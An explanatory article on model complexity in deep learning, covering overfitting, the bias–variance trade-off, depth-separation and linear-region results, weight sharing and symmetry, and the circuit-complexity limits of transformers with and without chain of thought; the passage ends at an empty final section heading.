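# Model complexity in deep learning and its link to overfitting and generalisation

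## What model complexity means and why it was expected to cause overfitting

Model complexity measures how complicated a function a model can express, or how complicated a function it has learned from data. Statisticians have long advised limiting complexity, because a model that is too complex fits the noise in the sample as well as the pattern, although one that is too simple misses the pattern. Many deep neural networks are far larger than this advice would allow and still predict well.

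A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. The usual notation is f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and θ is the list of adjustable numbers, the parameters. The network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. A common choice, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. With one layer of m units between input and output, the whole function is

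f(x; θ) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

where σ is the activation function and the parameters are all the a's, w's and b's. If x has d components, that makes m(d + 2) parameters. The number of units in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth.

A network's architecture is the kind, number and width of its layers and its activation function, all of which the designer fixes before training. Each setting of the parameters θ gives a function, and the set of all these functions is called the model class or hypothesis space. Training searches this set. The standard algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, starts from random parameters. It then repeatedly computes the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the right answers, on a small batch of examples and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the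 training data is an epoch.

Training error is the average error on the examples used for training. Test error is the average error on fresh examples from the same source, which practitioners estimate using held-out data. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A model underfits when it is too simple to capture the pattern, so both errors stay high. It overfits when it fits chance features of the training sample and this raises its test error. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, describes overfitting as a comparison in which one function has lower training error than another but does worse on new data. A gap alone therefore doesn't prove overfitting, since the function with the larger gap may still have the lower test error. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including the noise. An overparameterised model has more parameters than it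 needs to interpolate.

### Capacity and effective complexity

Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Complexity of Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, separate two meanings of the word. Expressive capacity belongs to the model class: how complicated the functions in it can be, whatever training finds. Effective complexity belongs to one function, the one a trained network computes once its parameters have their final values. If C(h) is the complexity of a single function h and H is the model class, then

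expressive capacity of H = sup { C(h) : h in H }

The supremum, "sup", is the least upper bound: the largest value in the set, or the value that the set approaches without reaching.

Their example is the quadratic ax² + bx + c. No choice of a, b and c gives anything more complicated than a parabola, so the expressive capacity of the class is quadratic. With a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, the function is x + 1, so its effective complexity is only linear. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, make the same distinction between what they call model complexity and function complexity, and remark that people often overlook it. Model complexity is only an upper limit on function complexity, so a very flexible model can always produce a very simple function, for instance when all its parameters are zero.

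The formula does not define C. For polynomials, the degree is a natural choice, but neural networks have no agreed equivalent. Much of the research consists of proposing definitions of C and testing whether they are useful.

According to Hu and colleagues, a network's complexity depends on its architecture, size, training procedure and data. The architecture determines which kinds of function the network can represent, and increasing its size lets it represent more of them. A deeper network can reproduce any shallower one of the same width and type, for example, because its extra layers can pass their input on unchanged. The training procedure affects which of these functions the network learns; a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, for instance, holds effective complexity down. The data matter because the same network, trained in the same way, learns a much simpler function when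 a flat boundary separates the categories than when it has to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. Roughly, architecture and size set the range of possible effective complexity, and training and data determine where in that range the network falls, although some measures of expressive capacity also depend on the data.

### Ten points and a polynomial

Polynomials show the classical worry in miniature. Take ten noisy measurements, with x running from about −5.8 to 9.1 and y from about 0.6 to 7.4, and fit the curve

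y = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_M x^M

by least squares, that is, with the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors on the ten points as small as possible. The degree M controls the expressive capacity. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, in the same units as y.

| Degree | Coefficients | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.251 | 1.859 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.255 | 0.771 |
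| 3 | 4 | 0.147 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.146 | 0.207 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.072 | 8.775 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.000 | 110.771 |

The straight line underfits, with high error on both the training points and new ones. The cubic does well on both. From degree 4 upward, the training error keeps falling while the test error rises. At degree 9, the polynomial has ten coefficients for ten points, so it passes through every point, but it predicts very badly elsewhere. Some test inputs lie outside the range of the training inputs (one is near −9.9), where high-degree polynomials rise or fall very steeply. The test error of 110.8 therefore exaggerates the error between the training points.

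The degree-9 class contains every cubic, including the one with a test error of 0.169, because setting the top six coefficients to zero gives a cubic. Least squares minimises only training error, so it selects the interpolating curve, which has none, over the cubic, which has a small amount. The bad fit therefore resulted from both the high expressive capacity that made it possible and the fitting rule that selected it.

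Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, changes the rule and keeps the large class. To the usual measure of misfit he adds a penalty

γ⁰w₀² + γ¹w₁² + γ²w₂² + …, with γ greater than 1

so that each further power of x costs more than the last. A polynomial fitted this way uses low powers where they suffice and brings in high ones only when the data call for them. On three regression problems of differing difficulty, over a range of training-set sizes, Wilson compared a plain quadratic, a plain degree-15 polynomial and a penalised degree-15 polynomial, averaging over 100 fits. The penalised one was as good as the others or better throughout. Such a preference for some functions over others that fit the data equally well is an inductive bias. Wilson's penalty helps because low powers carry most of the pattern in problems like these; on a target made mainly of high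 powers the same preference would get in the way.

### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

The general argument for expecting complex models to overfit rests on a piece of algebra. Suppose that the right answer for an input x is y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true function and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A learner that receives a random training set S produces a function h_S. Let h̄(x) be its average prediction at x over all the training sets it might have received. The error on a fresh example then splits into three parts:

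h_S(x) − y = [h_S(x) − h̄(x)] + [h̄(x) − f(x)] − ε

Square both sides and average over training sets and noise. The cross terms vanish, because the first bracket averages to zero over training sets and the fresh noise ε averages to zero independently of them. What remains is the bias–variance decomposition:

expected squared error = [h̄(x) − f(x)]² + average of [h_S(x) − h̄(x)]² + σ²

The first term is the squared bias, the error that remains whichever sample is drawn. The second is the variance, which measures how much predictions change from sample to sample. The last term, σ², is noise that no model can remove. A straight line fitted to curved data has high bias because it stays straight whatever ten points it is fitted to. A degree-9 polynomial through ten points has high variance because a small change in one measurement can change the whole curve.

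In ordinary linear regression with n training points and p ≤ n coefficients, the variance averages σ²p/n over the training inputs, where σ² is the noise variance. It therefore grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and at p = n it equals σ² because the model fits all of the noise in the training data. If bias falls with complexity and variance rises, their sum is U-shaped, so test error falls to a minimum at some intermediate complexity and then rises. The practical advice is to choose the complexity at that minimum.

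Neal traces the bias-variance trade-off back to the statistician Ulf Grenander, who in 1952 called it an "uncertainty principle". It entered neural-network research through a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman, Élie Bienenstock and René Doursat, who wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Neal lists seven textbooks that teach it. In the 1992 paper, two older methods, nearest neighbours and kernel regression, gave clean U-shaped curves on handwritten digits, but the variance of the neural networks fell over much of the range as the number of units grew. Geman and his colleagues attributed this to training that had not fully converged. Neal and his collaborators later measured bias and variance in modern networks and found that both could fall as the networks got wider.

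The bias-variance decomposition writes error as a sum that includes bias and variance terms, but this doesn't mean that one must rise when the other falls. In linear regression, the variance formula σ²p/n increases with the number of coefficients p, but it applies only when there are at least as many data points n as coefficients. Neal shows that beyond that point, the variance no longer grows with the number of parameters.

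Learning theory supplied a second reason to fear large classes. A generalisation bound is a theorem that caps test error, with high probability, by training error plus a term for complexity. The simplest one applies to a class with a finite number |H| of functions and an error that lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, every function in the class satisfies

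test error ≤ training error + √[ (ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ]

The more functions there are to choose from, the likelier it is that one of them fits the sample by luck. For a million functions, a thousand examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.094, so with at least 95% probability no function's test error exceeds its training error by more than 9.4 percentage points. For a trillion functions the figure rises to 12.5 points, which is a weaker guarantee. But the theorem only sets an upper limit, so a large class may still generalise well. Neal points out that showing large classes must do badly would take a lower bound that holds in realistic cases.

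### Networks with more parameters than examples

Modern practice has gone against the advice to stop at the bottom of the U. Developers of large models plan around scaling laws, fitted formulas for loss as a function of model size, data and computation. For the number of parameters N, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the typical form

loss ≈ (N_c / N)^α + L_∞

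where N_c and α are constants fitted to a given family of models and task, and L_∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes. If α were 0.1, doubling N would cut the removable part by about 7 percent. The curve only goes down. It describes models whose data and computation are not the bottleneck, though, so on its own it does not refute the U, which concerns a growing model and a fixed sample. Lavie and colleagues also caution that the exponents vary with the way the network learns and with the preparation of the data.

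A more direct challenge comes from networks trained on a fixed and fairly small dataset. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images. One of them, a reduced version of the image-recognition network Inception, had 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 per training image. It classified all the training images correctly, and between 86 and 89 percent of the test images, depending on which of the usual precautions against overfitting were switched on. It scored 86 percent when all the precautions they varied were switched off.

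The finite-class bound is vacuous here, meaning that it guarantees no more than what is true of any model. If each parameter takes up 32 bits, the class has at most 2 to the power 52,780,864 members, and the complexity term is about 19, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The number of parameters is not much help either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a plain network with one hidden layer and 1,209,866 parameters also fitted the training images perfectly, but it got only about half of the test images right.

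The Inception network fitted the same images just as perfectly after the researchers had given them random labels, so an inability to memorise cannot explain its success either. Its model class therefore contains functions that are right on every training image and no better than guessing on new ones, much as the degree-9 polynomials include wild curves through all ten points. Least squares produced one of those curves, but training the network on the true labels produced a function that gets most new photographs right, even though its training error was no lower than that of the functions that fail on new images.

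## How depth, width and weight sharing set what a network can compute

A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, provided that the layer is wide enough. This is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in early versions in 1989. Take a continuous function g on a closed and bounded set K of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0. If the activation function σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then some width m and some setting of the parameters give

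|a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K

With enough ReLU units, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy. This isn't true if the activation function is a polynomial of degree r, because the network's output is then a polynomial of degree at most r, however many units it has.

The theorem puts no limit on the layer's width m, so the layer may have to be enormous. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. It covers networks of every width, whereas a real network has a fixed size and limited expressive capacity. Researchers therefore study how much a network of a given size can compute, and whether its units can compute more when arranged in one wide layer or in many narrow ones.

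### Composing a tent function

The graph of the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), is two straight lines that meet at a corner. Each unit in the first layer applies the ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs, so its output is linear except for a bend where the sum crosses zero. Adding or composing piecewise linear functions gives another piecewise linear function, so a ReLU network of any depth is piecewise linear. If the input is a single number, the network's graph is a chain of straight pieces, and the number of pieces is one measure of complexity. A network with one hidden layer of n units has at most n + 1 pieces, because each unit adds at most one corner.

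Depth can do far better than this, as Telgarsky (2015) showed in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. The construction starts from a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, falls back to 0 at x = 1, and is zero elsewhere:

t(x) = σ(2σ(x) − 4σ(x − 1/2))

The two inner units produce the tent between x = 0 and x = 1. The third unit, the outer ReLU, only keeps the function at zero beyond x = 1.

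Applying t to its own output gives two tents, or four pieces. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, t(x) rises from 0 to 1, so t(t(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, t(x) falls back from 1 to 0, and t(t(x)) traces another. Each further application doubles the number of pieces. Ten applications give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces and need only ten layers of two units, because each layer's weights can include the sum from the layer before. A network with one hidden layer needs a unit for each of the 1,023 corners between the pieces, which takes 3,069 parameters instead of 60.

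If one function has p pieces and another has q, their sum has at most p + q, but feeding one into the other can give as many as pq. Adding units to a layer therefore adds pieces, while adding layers can multiply them. Telgarsky's upper limit for l layers of m ReLU units is (2m)^l pieces, so doubling the width multiplies the limit by 2^l, while doubling the depth squares it.

A function with fewer pieces might still come close to the sawtooth, so Telgarsky also bounded the error. Take n evenly spaced points with labels that alternate between 0 and 1, and let a network predict 1 wherever its output is at least 1/2. A function with p pieces crosses the level 1/2 at most 2p − 1 times, so its prediction is constant on each of at most 2p intervals. In any interval that holds three or more points, at least a third of the predictions are wrong. It follows that

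error ≥ (n − 4p) / 3n

With 1,024 points and one hidden layer of 127 units, the number of linear pieces, p, is at most 128 and the error is at least 1/6, while the deep sawtooth network classifies every point correctly.

In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) generalised this into a depth-separation theorem. For every whole number k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that no network with at most k layers and at most 2^k units can approximate closely. The average difference over the unit cube is at least 1/64. The theorem shows that depth reduces the number of units needed only when k is fairly large. At k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units, and the theorem rules out only shallower networks with up to 1,024. At k = 20, the figures are 24,012 and more than a million. The theorem also covers convolutional networks. *Approximation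 Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, compares it to older theorems showing that circuits of logic gates can also need to be exponentially larger when they have fewer layers.

Depth separation results apply to particular functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, cautions that practical tasks may not have this structure and that training may not find the compact deep solution. The sawtooth is also steep, with a slope of 1,024 after ten applications, so changing the input by a thousandth can move the output from 0 to 1. Depth separation does not require such steepness, as Eldan and Shamir (2015) showed in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*. They proved an exponential gap between two and three layers using functions whose steepness grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

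### Counting linear regions

With two or more inputs, the straight pieces become flat ones, each lying over its own part of the input space. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, define a linear region as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network is linear. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit contributes one straight boundary, so the problem reduces to a classical one, the number of parts into which n hyperplanes can cut a space of d dimensions. The maximum is

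C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. For a deep network with layers of widths n₁, …, n_L, none smaller than d, Montúfar and colleagues proved that the maximum is at least

(⌊n₁/d⌋ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋)^d × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d)]

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Take two inputs and four layers of eight units. The formula gives (4 × 4 × 4)² × 37 = 151,552 regions. One hidden layer with the same 32 units can have at most 529. If the shallow network gets 62 units, so that both networks have 248 parameters, its maximum is still only 1,954.

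Montúfar and colleagues explain the difference with an analogy to folding paper. A layer can map several separate parts of its input space onto the same outputs, as folding brings different parts of a sheet together. Any pattern the later layers compute from those outputs then appears in every one of those parts. The deep network in the example gets its 151,552 regions through this repetition, and its 248 parameters are too few to shape them all independently. A high region count therefore doesn't imply that the network can fit an equally large number of arbitrary data points.

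### Random and trained weights

The region counts above are maxima over all possible weights. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) objected that nobody had shown a trained network to resemble these hand-built ones. They studied random weights instead, as a network has at the start of training, and measured trajectory length. As the input moves along a curve, the outputs of a layer trace a curve z(t) of their own, with length

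∫ ‖dz/dt‖ dt

For ReLU layers of width k, with random weights of variance σ_w²/k, their published theorem put the expected length after D layers at no less than about

(σ_w √k / √(k + 1))^D × original length

If σ_w is well above 1, this grows exponentially with depth, while width has little effect. A companion paper, *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), found similar growth in random networks with large weights and the S-shaped tanh activation. It also proved that a single hidden layer of such units, whatever its weights, can lengthen a circle by at most a factor proportional to the square root of the layer's width.

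The ReLU theorem contained an error. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, found that a factor of 2 was missing from the denominator, which the original researchers confirmed. In wide layers, the quantity raised to the power D is therefore about σ_w/2. Practitioners usually start ReLU networks with σ_w = √2, which keeps signals at a stable size from layer to layer. The corrected lower bound then shrinks by a factor of about 0.71 per layer, where the published one grew by 1.41, so it gives no evidence of growth. For this standard starting point, Hanin and colleagues proved that the ratio of output length to input length averages approximately

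C √(n_out/n_in) × exp[−(5/8)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)]

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs, n₁, n₂ and so on are the widths of the hidden layers, and C is a constant close to 1. Ten hidden layers of 100 units reduce the expected length by about 6 percent.

Trajectory length, which reflects how sensitive the output is to the input, does grow exponentially with depth when the weights are larger. Multiplying every weight by c, and scaling the biases to match, multiplies the length by c to the power of the depth. In a 50-layer network, making the weights 10 percent larger multiplies the length by 117. Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, starting with weights at the standard scale, where the length did not grow exponentially with depth. The weights grew during training, and the exponential growth appeared. Batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs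 of each layer, kept the length down. Trajectory length therefore depends on the scale of the weights as well as on the architecture.

The number of regions behaves differently, since stretching a function creates no new corners. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that in a randomly initialised ReLU network, the average number of regions along a line segment is roughly proportional to the segment's length times the number of units, regardless of how the units are divided into layers. A unit creates a boundary between regions wherever its input crosses its threshold. It can create many boundaries along one line only if its input crosses the threshold many times, which requires very steep functions or carefully coordinated weights. Random weights rarely provide either, so each unit adds a constant number of boundaries on average.

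Montúfar and colleagues pointed out that a sufficiently small change in the weights destroys no regions, so a network with very many regions is surrounded by others with at least as many. But the change may have to be very small. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, most of the teeth disappeared.

In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), the same two researchers extended the result to regions of the full input space. With d inputs and N ≥ d units, the average number per unit volume is at most

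(TN)^d / d!

where T is a constant that does not depend directly on depth. The proof assumes that no two connections share a weight, that the values inside the network do not change too steeply with the input, and that the thresholds are spread out. With fewer units than inputs, the bound becomes 2^N. No ReLU network can exceed that number anyway, and one hidden layer can reach it. For a small network that reads images with hundreds of pixels, the theorem therefore rules nothing out over the full space, and the informative results are those for lines and planes through it.

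The theorem covers trained weights only if the steepness and the thresholds continue to meet its conditions during training, which nobody has proved. The evidence comes from experiments in which Hanin and Rolnick trained several small fully connected networks, where every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The networks reached between 95 and 98 percent test accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Over 20 epochs, the number of regions along lines through the input space dipped slightly and then recovered, staying close to the number of units throughout.

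Hanin and Rolnick then trained a network with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for random points in a plane, a task where having many regions should help. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions at the start. The count rose as the network memorised more points, but never exceeded a small multiple of that figure, and training failed on the largest sets. By this measure, the effective complexity of the trained networks was far below their expressive capacity and close to that of random networks. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help more by making networks easier to train than by making them more expressive.

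### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) tested whether the functions that deep networks learn require depth. They used networks to identify the basic sounds in TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech. A network with three hidden layers got 21.9 percent of the sounds wrong, while one with a single hidden layer and about the same number of parameters, 12 million, got 23.1 percent wrong.

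Ba and Caruana then trained a shallow network of that size to imitate a teacher, a group of nine convolutional networks with an error of 18.5 percent. They discarded the original labels of the 1.1 million training examples and trained the shallow network to match the teacher's numerical scores for every possible sound. These scores carry more information than a label because they show which wrong answers the teacher scored almost as high as the right one. The shallow network's error was 21.6 percent, slightly lower than the deep network's.

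The shallow model class therefore contained the accurate function, but ordinary training on the labels had failed to find it. The student still did not match its teacher, even with 180 million parameters, which brought its error down to 20.0 percent. It was as accurate as a deep network trained only on the labels.

The case for shallow networks is weaker on photographs. For CIFAR-10, Ba and Caruana had to give the student one convolutional layer and about 30 times as many parameters as a single teacher network. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with comparable parameter counts in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* and concluded that they do. Their teacher was a group of 16 networks, each with eight convolutional layers, that classified 93.8 percent of test images correctly. The students had up to four convolutional layers and between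 1 and 31.6 million parameters. They did not need to be as deep as the teacher, but only those with several convolutional layers came close to its accuracy.

A failed imitation is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the right weights may exist even if training didn't find them. Urban and colleagues reduced this risk with an automated search over learning rates, layer widths and other settings. Their result shows what current training methods can get from shallow networks of a given size, which may be less than what they could compute.

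### Weight sharing and built-in symmetry

Convolution changes the set of functions a network can compute. In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every input. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. To turn a 32 × 32 greyscale image into another of the same size, a fully connected layer needs 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights, while a 3 × 3 filter needs nine.

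Any convolutional layer is equivalent to a fully connected one in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat the same few values. The convolutional model class is therefore a subset of the fully connected class with the same layer sizes, so its expressive capacity cannot be higher. It excludes, among others, functions that treat the same pattern differently in different places. Away from the edges, shifting the input of a convolutional layer shifts its output. Transformers, the networks behind language models, likewise reuse their weights at every position in a text.

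Weight sharing suits photographs because an object stays the same wherever it appears in the image. Ba and Caruana found that fully connected networks did badly on CIFAR-10 at any depth. One with two hidden layers and about 10 million parameters misclassified 57.8 percent of the test images. But the advantage of convolutional networks depends on the task. In *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), shallow fully connected networks estimated the average colour of an image more accurately than deep convolutional ones. An average depends on the whole image at once and needs no hierarchy of local features.

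Other symmetries can be built in too. If a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An architecture with this property for every setting of its weights is called equivariant. It is a common view that such constraints matter less as models grow, because a large unconstrained network can learn the symmetry from data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four types of network to predict energies and forces on up to 34 million molecular structures, and fitted the loss to

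loss ≈ A/N^α + B/D^β and, for the best use of a computing budget C, loss ≈ F/C^γ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and A, B and F are constants. Larger exponents mean faster improvement.

| Architecture | How it treats geometry | α (parameters) | β (data) | γ (compute) | Fall in loss with 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 | 28% |
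| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Higher-order quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 | 60% |

The symmetric networks improved faster on all three counts, so their lead widened with scale. They also gained more from each added parameter, even though their constraints exclude many functions. The true energies and forces obey the symmetry, so the constraints exclude only incorrect functions, and all the parameters can be used to distinguish among the rest.

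Encouraging symmetry during training did not have the same effect. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a penalty for errors on randomly rotated copies of each molecule, which influences the function training selects from the same model class. The unconstrained network made somewhat better use of data, but γ did not change, and training on the extra copies took about six times as much computation. In another test, with 1 percent of the data and 100 epochs of training, the unconstrained network overfitted unless it saw rotated copies, and with them it only recovered its original exponent of about 0.14.

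Besides symmetry, the four architectures differ in how many atoms they consider together and how much computation each parameter requires. GemNet-OC did better than EGNN although it handles only distances and angles, which suggests that the number of atoms considered together also matters. In a cleaner comparison within eSEN, allowing higher-order quantities raised the compute exponent, consistent with the main result. The largest models in the study had to fit on a single 40-gigabyte graphics processor, so the trend may not hold at larger scales. Earlier in 2025, Brehmer and colleagues had reported that, on a different geometric task, unconstrained networks trained on transformed copies of the data could match equivariant ones given enough compute.

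## What transformers can and cannot compute

The networks in the previous section take inputs of a fixed size, such as an image with a set number of pixels. A transformer takes strings of any length and uses the same weights at every position, so theorists measure its expressive capacity by fixing the number of layers and asking which problems some setting of the weights can solve as the input grows.

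The input is a string of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Each layer then updates all n vectors in two stages. Attention gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small feedforward network then transforms each vector separately. For attention, three weight matrices turn the vector at position i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Position i receives

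Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)

and d is the number of components in a query. The weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1, and the positions whose keys best match the query get the most weight. This is softmax attention, the usual kind in practice. In a language model, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, and the last vector determines the next token.

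A transformer layer updates all positions at once, so each layer counts as one parallel step, and the number of steps does not grow with the input length n. Theorists therefore compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that turn n bits into a yes or a no. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for every n, and a simple recipe for building them. The number of gates must be polynomial in n, meaning at most n^c for some constant c.

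The most important classes for transformers are these:

- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, each with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Multiplication, division and sorting are all in TC0.
- **NC1** allows the depth to grow in proportion to log n, but its AND and OR gates take only a fixed number of inputs. It contains every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one pass through the string.

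Every TC0 problem is also in NC1, and every NC1 problem is in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A smaller class, AC0, is TC0 without the majority gates.

### The limit for a fixed number of layers

The main upper bound is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if it stores each number in about log n bits. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) credits this result to several groups. The bound holds for softmax attention and for average hard attention, a simplified kind that splits all the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions.

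The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. Arithmetic on numbers of log n bits takes constant depth. Averaging over n positions is the hardest part and needs majority gates, but it also takes constant depth. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of constant depth, and so does a stack of a fixed number of layers. The limit holds even if the network's width grows polynomially with n. With that much width, transformers can solve every problem in TC0.

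The limit on what a transformer can compute depends on the precision assumed. Numbering n positions takes log n bits, or about 20 bits for a million tokens. If the number of bits stays constant as the input grows, a transformer cannot attend evenly to a long string, and the limit drops to AC0, which provably excludes the majority function. Unlimited precision can raise the limit considerably, but most theorists regard it as unrealistic.

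### Composing permutations of five objects

Suppose five objects start in the order ABCDE, and a list of n instructions rearranges them. The problem is to decide whether they end up in their original order. Let s swap the first two objects, and let r move every object one place to the right, with the last one going to the front. Applying s and then r gives BACDE and then EBACD. Applying r and then s gives EABCD and then AEBCD. The result depends on the order of the instructions, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough. If every instruction were r, counting would be enough, because the objects return to their original order exactly when n is a multiple of five. That easier problem is in TC0.

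Composing a list of n permutations of five objects one at a time takes n steps, but a circuit can do it faster by combining neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. A list of 1,024 permutations takes ten rounds. Each round needs only constant depth because there are only 120 permutations of five objects. The total depth therefore grows with the logarithm of n, which puts the problem in NC1. Nobody has found a constant-depth method.

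David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing a list of permutations of five objects is NC1-complete, as Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. Every problem in NC1 can be translated into this one so simply that a constant-depth solution would put all of NC1 inside TC0. If the two classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve the problem for lists of every length. The same difficulty arises in other tasks that track a changing state, such as following the moves of a chess game or the variables in a program.

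The limit concerns what happens as lists get longer, and it implies little about lists of any one length. Eighteen rounds of pairing are enough to combine 262,144 permutations, which is about the number of tokens some language models accept. A model with enough layers could therefore, in principle, handle every list that fits into its input.

That TC0 differs from NC1 still appears to be a conjecture in late 2026. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that even whether TC0 equals the much larger class P is an open question. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) connects the problem to depth separation in feedforward networks. For ReLU networks with binary inputs, yes-or-no outputs and bounded precision, proving that an explicit function needs ever more layers would also prove that the function is outside TC0.

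AI systems have since settled several famous problems in complexity theory. In October they proved the unique games conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximation algorithms, though Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, saw no progress towards P ≠ NP in that month's results. In November they proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about circuits that add and multiply. Such circuits may be much weaker than circuits of logic gates, and according to the Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. A day later, after an AI proof showed that matrix multiplication needs more than about n² operations, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now expected a proof of P ≠ NP before long. Neither of these last two posts reports a separation of TC0 from NC1.

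### What chain of thought adds

A language model can generate intermediate tokens before it answers, which is known as chain of thought. Each token requires a pass through all the layers and then becomes part of the input for the next pass. Generating k tokens therefore takes k sequential passes, so the number of serial steps can grow while the number of layers stays fixed.

This makes the permutation problem easy. The first generated token records the arrangement after the first instruction. For each later token, attention retrieves the latest arrangement and the next instruction, and the feedforward network combines them. With 120 arrangements and 120 possible instructions, the network has to cover 14,400 cases, however long the list is. The nth token gives the final arrangement.

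How much a transformer gains depends on the number of tokens it generates. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known results for a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision:

| Tokens generated | Attention | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | Softmax | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Average hard | All linear-time problems, and none that need more than quadratic time |
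| Polynomial in n | Average hard | Exactly P |
| Unlimited | Softmax | Everything a computer can solve, given unlimited time and memory |

One half of the result for P is simple, because a computer can work out each token in polynomial time, and so can work out polynomially many tokens in polynomial time. The other half requires showing that a transformer can simulate any polynomial-time computation. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer whose head reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each token the transformer generates records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved.

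To produce the next token, the transformer needs the symbol now under the head, but no single token holds the whole tape. It finds the symbol in three stages:

1. It adds up the recorded movements to get the current position of the head.
2. Attention finds the most recent step at which the head was in the same position.
3. The token for that step gives the symbol that the machine wrote there.

The feedforward network then applies the machine's rule for that state and symbol. The simulation uses about one token per step, so an algorithm that takes n² steps needs about a million tokens for an input of length 1,000.

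### Growing depth, padding and low precision

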